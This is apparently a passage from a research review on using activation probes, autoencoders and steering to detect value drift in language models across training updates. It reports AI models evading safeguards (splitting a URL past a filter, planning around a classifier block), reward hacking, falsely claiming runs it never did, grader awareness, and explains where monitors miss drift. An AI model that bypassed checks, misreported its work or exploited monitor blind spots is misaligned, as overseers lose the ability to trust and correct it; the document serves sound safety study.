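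Other directions had effects that their labels did not suggest. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Without the steering test, a developer would have no reason to treat a rise in calmness as a warning.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes much broader monitoring. Probes ran on every transcript for most of post-training, and Claude models again sorted what the probes flagged. A probe for boredom unexpectedly caught a case of reward hacking, so a probe can be useful even when its label has little to do with what it finds.

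To interpret the flagged transcripts, Anthropic mainly used natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. An NLA consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and another that turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

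These descriptions sometimes include things the model doesn't write. In one test, Mythos 5 had no permission to use the internet. It wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. The NLA described a trick for bypassing the filter. But Anthropic warns that NLAs can invent details, and that a description shows only that the model associates a concept with its situation, not that it is acting on that concept.

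Anthropic tested the influence of one concept, grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its work as something a grader will score. In certain coding tasks, grader awareness became more common during training. Anthropic also tried to measure it with sparse autoencoders but failed, perhaps because the autoencoders had no suitable feature for such a complex concept. A developer who relied only on sparse autoencoders could have missed the increase.

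Steering against grader awareness lowered the reward and made Mythos 5 less likely to advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions, so the encoded concept had some influence on these habits. But the habits also became less common when the researchers rewrote the training prompts to resemble real use, even though the NLA readings of grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts evidently affected the habits too.

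Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of Mythos 5 than the one it released and did not report whether the effect of steering changed during training. The card does not return to the finding that features' causal effects shift during post-training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) doesn't discuss that finding in its white-box section either. It uses NLAs to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot. In one, the model wrote that a game strategy had won decisively in its "runs", though it could not run the game. The NLA described the experiment as invented. This is useful evidence about one episode, but it includes no causal test of any feature.

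Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Mythos 5.2 includes a goal-guarding evaluation, which tests whether a model tries to protect its goals from training. A model that did so would keep bad goals as readily as good ones.

### Whether activation readings help to predict behaviour

If readings reveal what drives a model's behaviour, they should help people predict how it would behave in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* using CHIVE, a system that looks for surprising behaviour and investigates its causes. CHIVE samples 30 responses to a prompt, and a language model picks out anything unexpected. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error,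 and the experiments suggested that misleading parameter names caused it.

The researchers tested whether a separate model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, could predict the measured results. They gave it a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five queries to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to explain activations. Predictors that used these tools did no better than a predictor that only read the transcript, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

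The tools sometimes provided a useful clue. In the coding case, an NLA described the model as generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. At other times the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

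The tools may still be useful despite this result. All three had helped in earlier auditing exercises on models that researchers had fine-tuned for those exercises. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and more sophisticated misconduct may have clearer internal representations. The tools could only read activations, so the study isn't evidence against steering or other interventions. Because the edits were to prompts, the study did not test whether readings can track a model through training.

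In one Mythos Preview session, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting, and the model planned a way around the block. Anthropic inferred from descriptions of the model's activations that it considered the workaround legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim like this is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the workaround forbidden. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive unless somebody tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the interpretability tools' findings with what someone could infer from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

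Transcripts may become a less useful alternative to internal readings. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work that can pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

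## How much evidence a stable reading gives

A stable reading is strong evidence that a value has persisted only if the reading would probably have changed if the value had drifted. The best argument for monitoring is that readings often shift when training changes a model's behaviour. In some experiments they shift so reliably that researchers can tell harmful training from harmless training by the activations alone.

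### Readings that moved with behaviour

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to build one. An automated procedure takes a plain description of a trait and collects activations with and without that trait. The vector is the difference between the two averages. A developer can track how far a model moves along it during training.

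Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction in the original model by contrasting prompts that embodied the trait with prompts that contradicted it. At every checkpoint they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts. For a trait with direction d, the reading was

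shift = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · d.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models on seven datasets, some of them harmful, such as one containing bad medical advice. They used four of the datasets to fit a statistical model that predicts, from the seven shifts, how often a checkpoint will give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On the other three datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

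A monitor built on a single persona vector for evil did less well, missing 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 25.5% of safe ones. The choice of traits also mattered. A monitor built on seven directions for traits such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

Any fine-tuning moves activations, so Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor detected more than movement. They trained models on answers to the same questions about extreme sports, dangerous in one condition and sensible in the other. Training on sensible answers moved Llama 3.1 8B's reading 72% as far as training on dangerous ones. The monitor still distinguished the conditions by the pattern across the seven traits, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

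Readings can also reveal drift that behavioural tests miss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. When the model reasoned before answering, as it does by default, a version trained on 75% harmful answers was no more likely than one trained on correct answers to seek resources beyond what its task needed. But its power-seeking reading had moved 71% as far as that of a version trained entirely on harmful answers. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the 75% version gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct answers. A developer who tested only the default setting would have missed this difference, but the reading would have given them a reason to test further.

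Sparse autoencoder features can track a change in behaviour too. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) trained autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. The features still described the chat models' activations fairly well, but different ones were active. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. Only 5 of these were among the top 64 in the base model. Deleting a direction built from the chat model's 64 features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%, while deleting one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%.

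When Gemma learned to refuse, the readings changed, and the features that changed helped to produce the refusals. However, turning a text predictor into an assistant is a much bigger change than a routine update. The experiment also involved a model gaining a behaviour, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning removed refusals and the harmfulness score barely changed.

Evidence from the Olmo models is mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that during supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B's failures to recall information from a prompt fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, while a probe's accuracy on the same information rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Later training stages changed both much less. But recall is an ability rather than a value, and in Sun and colleagues' study, preference optimisation did lower Olmo 3 7B's safety-related values.

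Some readings would barely change during that stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for a model's recognition that it is being tested, at successive stages of Olmo's training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 between the base model and the later versions, but at least 0.998 among the later versions. This shows that a direction can stay almost the same through a stage of training that can change a model's values. It does not show that a monitor missed such a change, because awareness of being tested is not a value and the two studies followed different versions of Olmo.

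### Changes during a conversation

A reading can also change without any training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared each model's average activations in these roles with its average when behaving normally as an assistant. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a model's position along it measures how far the model is from its usual character.

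The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

To test whether the reading predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, measured their position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between the reading and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the correlation squared). It doesn't account for more partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant without distinguishing good characters from bad ones.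 Models playing angels and demons were similarly far from the assistant, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers.

The axis influences behaviour. When the researchers kept activations along it from falling below a typical level, harmful answers to requests that used role-play to get past refusals fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Models near the assistant end very rarely answered harmful questions, so a normal reading was more informative than an abnormal one.

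A normal reading applies only to the conversation in which the developer took it. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A developer who repeats the same coding prompts after each update could therefore get the same reading every time, even if the model moves far from its usual character when it talks with users in distress.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe can fail after an update because the model now represents the concept differently, even if it treats the concept as before. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. The study fitted linear probes to two open models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update. With several layers and training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 test conditions.

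Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of conditions. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of conditions, depending on the method. In about one in seven conditions, AUROC after fine-tuning was below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

In 42 conditions Duan checked, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern in models that were still training. Frozen probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 more training steps, but the information remained fully recoverable. An alarm from a frozen probe after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's values have drifted.

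How often a frozen probe failed also depended on the concept. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of conditions, those for harmfulness in 36%, and those related to refusal in only 8%. The refusal-related probes separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, and they held up well even after fine-tuning aimed at refusal and safety. That stability is useful to a developer who wants to keep filtering requests, but it also suggests that the probes could miss changes in refusal. Whether they did depends on how much the models' refusals changed, which AUROC doesn't measure.

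Developers can repair a frozen probe without new labels. They run the old and new models on the same prompts, fit a linear map that turns the new activations back into the old ones, and apply the probe to the mapped activations. In Duan's tests, this method repaired all 111 stale probes in a smaller set of 216 conditions.

The repair can also erase evidence of drift. In the small model of benefit and harm, where the score is benefit − 5 × harm, a request with activation (3, 1) scores −2, so the model declines it. If an update halves the harm entry of every activation and leaves the later part of the model unchanged, the same request has activation (3, 0.5) and scores +0.5, so the model helps. A frozen probe that reads the harm entry detects the change, because its reading falls from 1 to 0.5. A map back to the old activations doubles the harm entry and restores the reading to 1, even though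 the model still uses 0.5. Tracking the accuracy of a refitted probe would also miss the change, since harmful and harmless requests are still perfectly separable.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an Olmo 3 model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the refitted probes showed no detectable trend. As the paper notes, the lack of a detectable trend doesn't prove that the encoding stayed constant.

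A frozen probe may raise alarms at a different rate after a model update even if its AUROC holds steady. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

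Training a model against a probe can make the probe's readings less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* notes that a frozen probe's score may fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

### Equal accuracy with different robustness

A probe's accuracy can also stay the same when an encoding becomes easier or harder to disrupt. Suppose a probe scores every harmful request +1 and every harmless one −1 before an update, and +3 and −3 afterwards. Its accuracy is 100% both times. But adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores would lower accuracy to about 69% before the update and 93% after it.

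*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) turned this idea into a measurement. The study fitted a probe at each layer, then added increasing amounts of noise to the activations and recorded how much noise it took to bring accuracy below 60%. An encoding counted as more fragile if it took less noise.

The study fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Charles Darwin as a control. Probes for morally loaded sentences ended with peak accuracies of 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. But the encoding was fragile at 10 of 16 layers after training on the repeated statements, compared with 6 for the fables and 7 for Darwin.

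Part of this difference came from the size of the activations, because the same amount of noise disrupts smaller ones more. With a correction for size, the model trained on repeated statements tolerated noise of 1.37 on average, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The estimated gap between that model and the one trained on fables was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91). So the effect is probably real, but how large it is remains uncertain.

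A developer could easily add this test to a monitor. It would catch some changes that don't show up in accuracy, but it still measures only the encoding.

### From a stable reading to a probability

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a value has drifted despite a stable reading:

P(drift | stable) = P(stable | drift) × P(drift) / P(stable).

The vertical bar means "given". The chance of a stable reading, P(stable), adds up the cases with drift and the cases without it.

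Suppose that 100 of 1,000 similar updates cause a value to drift, and that the reading stays stable in 95% of the updates without drift and 60% of those with drift. That gives 855 stable readings without drift and 60 with it, so a stable reading lowers the chance of drift only from 10% to 6.6% (60 of 915). If the reading stays stable in only 5% of the updates with drift, the chance falls to 0.6% (5 of 860).

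The result depends mostly on P(stable | drift), the monitor's miss rate. The table varies this rate and keeps the other two assumptions fixed. It includes miss rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured, along with the two hypothetical ones.

| Situation | Miss rate | Chance of drift after a stable reading |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and training method | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical good monitor | 5% | 0.6% |
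| Training that updates all the weights instead of small add-ons | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Hypothetical poor monitor | 60% | 6.6% |
| Key datasets missing when the researchers fitted the monitor | 68.0% | 7.4% |
| Monitor transferred to an unfamiliar model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 10.5% |

These are all versions of one method, and its miss rate ranged from almost zero to 100%. Refitting the monitor on data from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its miss rate on that model to 16.4%, but this required training the model on harmful data and measuring how its behaviour changed. A monitor fitted to a well-behaved starting model also failed to detect models that were already misaligned when training began.

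The 95% figure for updates without drift is also uncertain. Kaplan found that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about one and a half times as far as fine-tuning on correct advice. Suppose correct advice moves the reading by 2 units and harmful advice moves it by 3. A monitor with a tolerance of 1 raises an alarm after both, and one with a tolerance of 4 misses both. A tolerance of 2.5 separates them, but another update might move the reading further for harmless reasons. Kaplan recommends comparing each model with one that has had a matching amount of harmless training, which takes extra work after every update.

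### Why the miss rate is unknown for real values

To estimate a miss rate, researchers need a sample of models whose values have drifted, and they must identify them without using the reading. So far they have mostly created such models by training on harmful answers, which may produce unusually visible drift. Developers worry more about drift from ordinary updates. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning, deliberately hidden behaviour or models that act differently when they recognise a test.

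Researchers also need a trustworthy test of whether a value has drifted. In Kaplan's experiment, the model trained on 75% harmful answers would count as unchanged with reasoning on and as badly changed with reasoning off. A study that tested it only with reasoning on would have recorded the monitor's correct alarm as false. If a model behaves well in every available test but would behave badly elsewhere, researchers would wrongly count a stable reading as a success for the monitor.

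Even accurate miss rates for several kinds of drift would not be enough without knowing how common each kind is. On fixed inputs, the miss rate for changes confined to later computation is 100%. Suppose that half of all drifts are of this kind and the monitor misses only 5% of the others. Its overall miss rate is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525,

and the chance of drift after a stable reading is 5.8%. If only a tenth of drifts are of this kind, the overall miss rate is 0.145 and the chance of drift is 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that drift that leaves a reading almost unchanged can happen in practice, but one known miss can't reveal how often it happens.

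Taking more readings helps only if the monitors fail for different reasons. If each monitor misses drift 60% of the time, a second stable reading with independent errors would lower the estimated chance of drift from 6.6% to 4.2%. A second probe on the same activations might add nothing, because neither probe would detect a change in later computation.

A monitor might still deserve considerable trust in a narrow setting. A company that repeatedly fine-tunes one model by one method could create harmful versions on purpose, measure what fraction its monitor misses, and use that as an estimate of the miss rate for its real updates. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the drift created for the test resembled any drift that real updates might cause.

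### Drift that builds up over many updates

When developers correct the drift they can see, undetected drift remains. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe this as a selection effect in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*. Developers retrain or replace an AI system that visibly drifts, and drift may recur later, but a system that drifts without triggering a detector stays in use.

Suppose that each update has a 10% chance of causing drift and that the monitor misses a fifth of drifts. The chance of invisible drift is then 2% per update. Suppose too that the developer fixes every visible drift before continuing, so that every saved version gives a normal reading. After 20 updates, the chance of at least one invisible drift is

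1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

After 35 updates it passes one half.

The calculation assumes that updates are independent and that the 2% rate is known. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the probability of invisible drift within 20 updates falls from 33% to 28%. But each correction is itself a round of training and may introduce more drift. The 33% figure also includes invisible changes in the value that are small or that a later update reverses, so it is not the probability that the model has become dangerous.

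Clymer and colleagues consider a stronger claim, that repeated modification generally makes an aligned system misaligned even if developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests. They simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents. Each agent had its own chance of drifting, and only some could be detected once they had drifted. They replaced detected agents with new ones that resembled the survivors. Misalignment built up increasingly slowly, because the replacements removed agents that drifted quickly. When the starting population had fewer agents that rarely drifted, much more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off.

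The stronger claim also faces the conceptual objection that it is unclear why random changes would produce misalignment that every detector misses. Random changes might easily make a system misaligned, because alignment is a very specific condition, but misalignment that every detector misses is a specific condition too. One possible answer is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but Clymer and colleagues know of no test of the claims behind this answer. They think the stronger claim is probably false for current language model agents, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly wrote benign reasoning.

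The 33% figure doesn't depend on the stronger claim, only on there being a small chance of invisible drift at each update and no process that later removes the drift. A long record of normal readings can't show that this chance is zero, because the developer would see the same record if the chance were 4%. At 4% per update, the probability of invisible drift after 20 updates would be 56%.

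## Testing a concept's influence again after each update

A developer can test whether a concept still affects a model's behaviour by repeating a causal test at every checkpoint. This requires a test battery, a fixed set of situations in which the value being tested ought to decide the outcome. If the concept is harm to others, the battery might contain 400 requests that the model ought to decline because they would cause harm. Many of these requests should be close calls.

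### Measuring influence alongside the reading

At each checkpoint t, the developer records three things:

- **The reading**, such as the AUROC of a harmfulness probe on the battery and a matching set of harmless requests.
- **The behaviour rate** B(t), here the share of the battery that the model declines.
- **The removal effect** E(t) = B(t) − B₀(t), where B₀(t) is the share that the model still declines after the developer deletes the harm direction from its activations.

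E will be large if the model refuses because of harm and small if it refuses for other reasons.

The developer has to keep the prompts, the layers and the method of scoring responses the same, or E may change when the model has not. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a different rule for extracting answers from the same text raised a model's measured accuracy on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. The developer should also check that the two files being compared contain different models, because duplicates would look perfectly stable on any monitor. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* leaves out one size of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, because some of the checkpoints had duplicate weights.

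### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model before and after an update, with 400 harmful requests in each condition.

| | AUROC | Refusals | Refusals with harm removed | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.97 | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| After the update | 0.97 | 93% | 78% | 15 points |

The reading is the same and refusals have fallen by only 2 points, so neither an activation monitor nor a behavioural test would flag the update. But removing the harm concept cut refusals from 380 to 80 before the update, and only from 372 to 312 afterwards. Refusals now depend largely on something else, unless the model also encodes harm in a way that the removal missed.

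The new basis might be a habit like refusing every request that mentions passwords, which could fail on harmful requests about something else.

Chance can't explain a fall this large. If the four rates come from independent samples, the standard error of the change in E is the square root of

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 400,

which is about 0.033. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6.5 points around the fall of 60. The interval covers only the luck of which requests were in the sample. It does not cover errors in finding the harm direction.

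Suppose instead that refusals had fallen to 35%, and to 20% with harm removed. E would again be 15 points, but an ordinary behavioural test would have caught this update. The removal test would still help explain it by showing that the model had lost mostly refusals that depended on harm.

E can also fall simply because there are fewer refusals to remove. If an update halved both of the original refusal rates, to 47.5% and 10%, E would fall from 75 points to 37.5, but removing the harm concept would still eliminate 79% of refusals. The developer should therefore record this share, E(t) / B(t), as well as E.

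### Showing that influence has not changed

After most updates, a developer will hope to find that E is the same as before. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to treat a non-significant result from an ordinary significance test as evidence of no change, because a real effect can also give a non-significant result if the sample is too small or the data too variable.

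Suppose a model refuses 38 of 40 requests before an update and 34 of 40 afterwards. The refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of 3. The interval includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of 20 points. A developer who accepted every update that showed no significant change could get more updates accepted by testing fewer requests.

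An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that nothing important has changed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version, called TOST (two one-sided tests). The developer first chooses a margin m, based on the smallest change that would matter. The developer then tests the hypothesis that the true change is −m or lower, and separately the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the change is smaller than m in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

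In the worked example, the 90% interval for the change in refusals runs from −4.8 to +0.8 points, so the model's behaviour passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The removal effect has changed by 60 points, so it fails the test with any sensible margin.

Estimating the change in E takes more data than estimating the change in the refusal rate, because comparing two removal effects combines the noise of four rates. Suppose the true rates are 95% and 20% both before and after an update. With 400 requests per condition, the 90% interval for the change in E extends about 5.3 points either side of the estimate, so the update would fail with a 5-point margin even if the estimated change were zero. With a 10-point margin, it would pass about 86% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, the developer would need about 1,400 requests per condition.

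These figures assume independent samples. Using the same requests in every condition usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences between requests partly cancel out. Singh estimates that with this pairing, comparing compressed models with the originals takes about a quarter as many test items.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data would defeat the purpose, since a wide enough margin makes anything pass. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment in which swapping an internal state changed 0.5% of a model's eventual answers, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The researchers had not set a bound in advance, so they rightly did not conclude that the answers were insensitive to that state. Few papers are this careful. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical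 margin beforehand.

The developer should compare each checkpoint with the version they originally approved as well as with the previous one. If the test allowed a drop of up to 10 points and E fell by 8 in each of five updates, every update would pass when compared with the one before, even though E had fallen by 40 points in total.

An unchanged rate can also hide changes in individual decisions. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, two versions of a model had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those, they got different items right. Saving the result for each request lets a developer check whether the updated model refuses different requests than before.

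### Which direction to remove

The removal effect depends on which direction the developer deletes. Fine-tuning often changes which direction encodes a concept, so the developer should find the direction again at each checkpoint, using the same method. The requests used to find the direction should not be in the battery.

Testing the original direction as well helps explain the result. If removing it has less effect than before, but removing the refitted direction doesn't, the encoding has probably moved. If both effects have shrunk, that suggests the concept of harm has lost influence. If only the refitted direction's effect has shrunk, refitting may have picked up another property that happens to separate the examples.

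Old directions can remain effective after further training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) took refusal directions found at different stages of training and tested them in the final versions of three models. In each model, four to six of these directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added individually. The paper's own training method produced these models, so they may not be typical, but a developer could reasonably delete old and new directions together as an additional test.

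Measuring how similar a concept's direction is before and after an update can't replace testing what happens when the direction is removed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from. Similarity was only weakly related to the loss of safety, and some models became much less safe even though the direction stayed almost the same.

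### Controls

Any change to the activations may disturb a model, so the developer needs to know how much of E is specific to harm. One control is to subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction. If u is the harm direction and v is a random direction, both of length 1, the two interventions are

h − (h · u)u and h − (h · u)v.

Deleting the component of h along v would change h too little, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction. If the random control lowered refusals from 93% to 90% in the worked example's updated model, 3 of the 15 percentage points might reflect general disturbance.

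Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studied refusals on political topics, also removed directions for sentiment and formality. The results also depended on the strength of the intervention. In Qwen3 8B, most refusals persisted at a strength of 2 and disappeared at 8, but at 20 the model's text became less coherent.

Incoherent text can inflate E. Suppose that after removal a model refuses 20% of requests, helps with 50% and writes gibberish for the other 30%. If the grader counts everything except a refusal as compliance, the gibberish counts too, and E is 75 points. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* excludes empty and degenerate outputs from its averages when it steers models. Excluding the gibberish here would give a refusal rate of 20/70, or 29%, and an E of 66 points. Reporting all three percentages is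 better, since the requests that produce gibberish may differ from the rest. Running the same removal on harmless requests would show whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

A developer should also decide in advance what would count as a failed test. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, one steering method failed a check the researchers had set beforehand, so they called the result uninterpretable.

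### Whether the encoding or the readout changed

A fall in E does not show which part of the model changed, but interchange tests can help identify it. Within one version, copying harm's value from harmless requests into similar harmful ones tests whether harm still has influence within its ordinary range of values.

The developer can also keep the request fixed and copy activations between versions, as *Weight Patching* (2026) describes. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time, between a base model and a version trained on human preferences. Replacing every activation at one layer in effect joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, as in Laubrock's stitching experiments.

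In the worked example, the developer could join the old lower layers to the new upper layers and repeat the removal test on this hybrid. If E returns to about 75 points, the update probably changed the encoding in the lower layers. If E stays near 15, the update probably changed the readout in the upper layers.

Sometimes both parts change, and the changes cancel. Recall the small model in which the score is benefit − 5 × harm, so that a request with benefit 3 and harm 1 scores −2. Suppose an update doubles the encoded harm and halves the weight on it. The score is 3 − 2.5 × 2 = −2, as before, but both hybrids behave differently:

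| | Old upper layers (weight 5) | New upper layers (weight 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old lower layers (harm 1) | −2 | +0.5 |
| New lower layers (harm 2) | −7 | −2 |

The hybrid of old lower layers and new upper layers helps with the request, though neither the old model nor the new one would. Swapping layers is therefore better for explaining a change in E than for detecting one.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this kind of dependence in real models by running all four combinations. At points where the base and fine-tuned models chose different tokens, Zhou measured how far the fine-tuned model's upper layers shifted the scores towards its own choice. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the shift averaged 0.76 with the base model's lower layers and 2.44 with the tuned model's. For a model trained on mathematics, the two figures were nearly equal,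 at 3.43 and 3.28. A developer who tested the updated upper layers only with the old lower layers could therefore badly underestimate how much the update had changed them. To check the method, Zhou also copied each model's activations back into itself, which reproduced its original scores exactly.

### Decodability, output and repair during pretraining

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (September 2026) tracks a reading, a behaviour and a causal test together. It concerns a model's memory for facts in its prompt, not its values. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. The paper tests whether a probe can decode the right answer from the activations at the end of the question.

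When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers steered the model towards the probe's answer with a vector half as long as the activation. In Pythia 1.4B, this corrected 1.9% of the model's failures early in pretraining and 66.8% late. At the last checkpoint, a vector of the same length in a wrong direction corrected only 7.7%. In a separate implementation, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over pretraining, while the model's accuracy reached only 61%.

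The paper cautions against taking the rise in repairs as evidence of growing influence. The model may have become more responsive to steering, or the probe may have become better at choosing what to steer towards. To investigate, the researchers also steered towards the correct answer, using the same kind of vector.

| Training step | Failures | Repaired by steering towards the correct answer | Repaired by steering towards the probe's answer |
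|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 |

By step 8,000, the model responded well to steering towards the correct answer. The two methods are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference of 183 repairs must come from failures where the probe was wrong. That means the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the failures at that step. Much of the later rise could come from better choices by the probe, though the totals aren't enough to tell. At step 1,000, even steering towards the correct answer hardly worked. The researchers also chose the layer separately at each checkpoint, which makes the checkpoints harder to compare. And a successful repair doesn't show that the model uses the same direction without steering.

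Counting only repairs also misses any correct answers that steering made wrong. Steering lowered the model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the last checkpoint.

A probe that decodes the right answer when the model gets it wrong does not prove that later layers discarded the information. In the paper's example, the right answer is equally likely to be A or B, and an activation records which it is. The model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model therefore always answers A and is wrong whenever B is right. A probe on the activation is correct in all of those cases. But the right answer can be read just as reliably from B's score, so the information did reach the output, where its effect was too small to change the model's answer.

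The same could be true of a model that recognises a request as harmful and grants it anyway. Recognising the harm may have made the model less inclined to help, but not enough to make it refuse. Developers should therefore record how strongly the model leans towards refusing, as well as how often it refuses.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) made the same kinds of measurement in six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each, with less encouraging results for steering. Probes separated the answers with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, all early in training, it made the answers worse.

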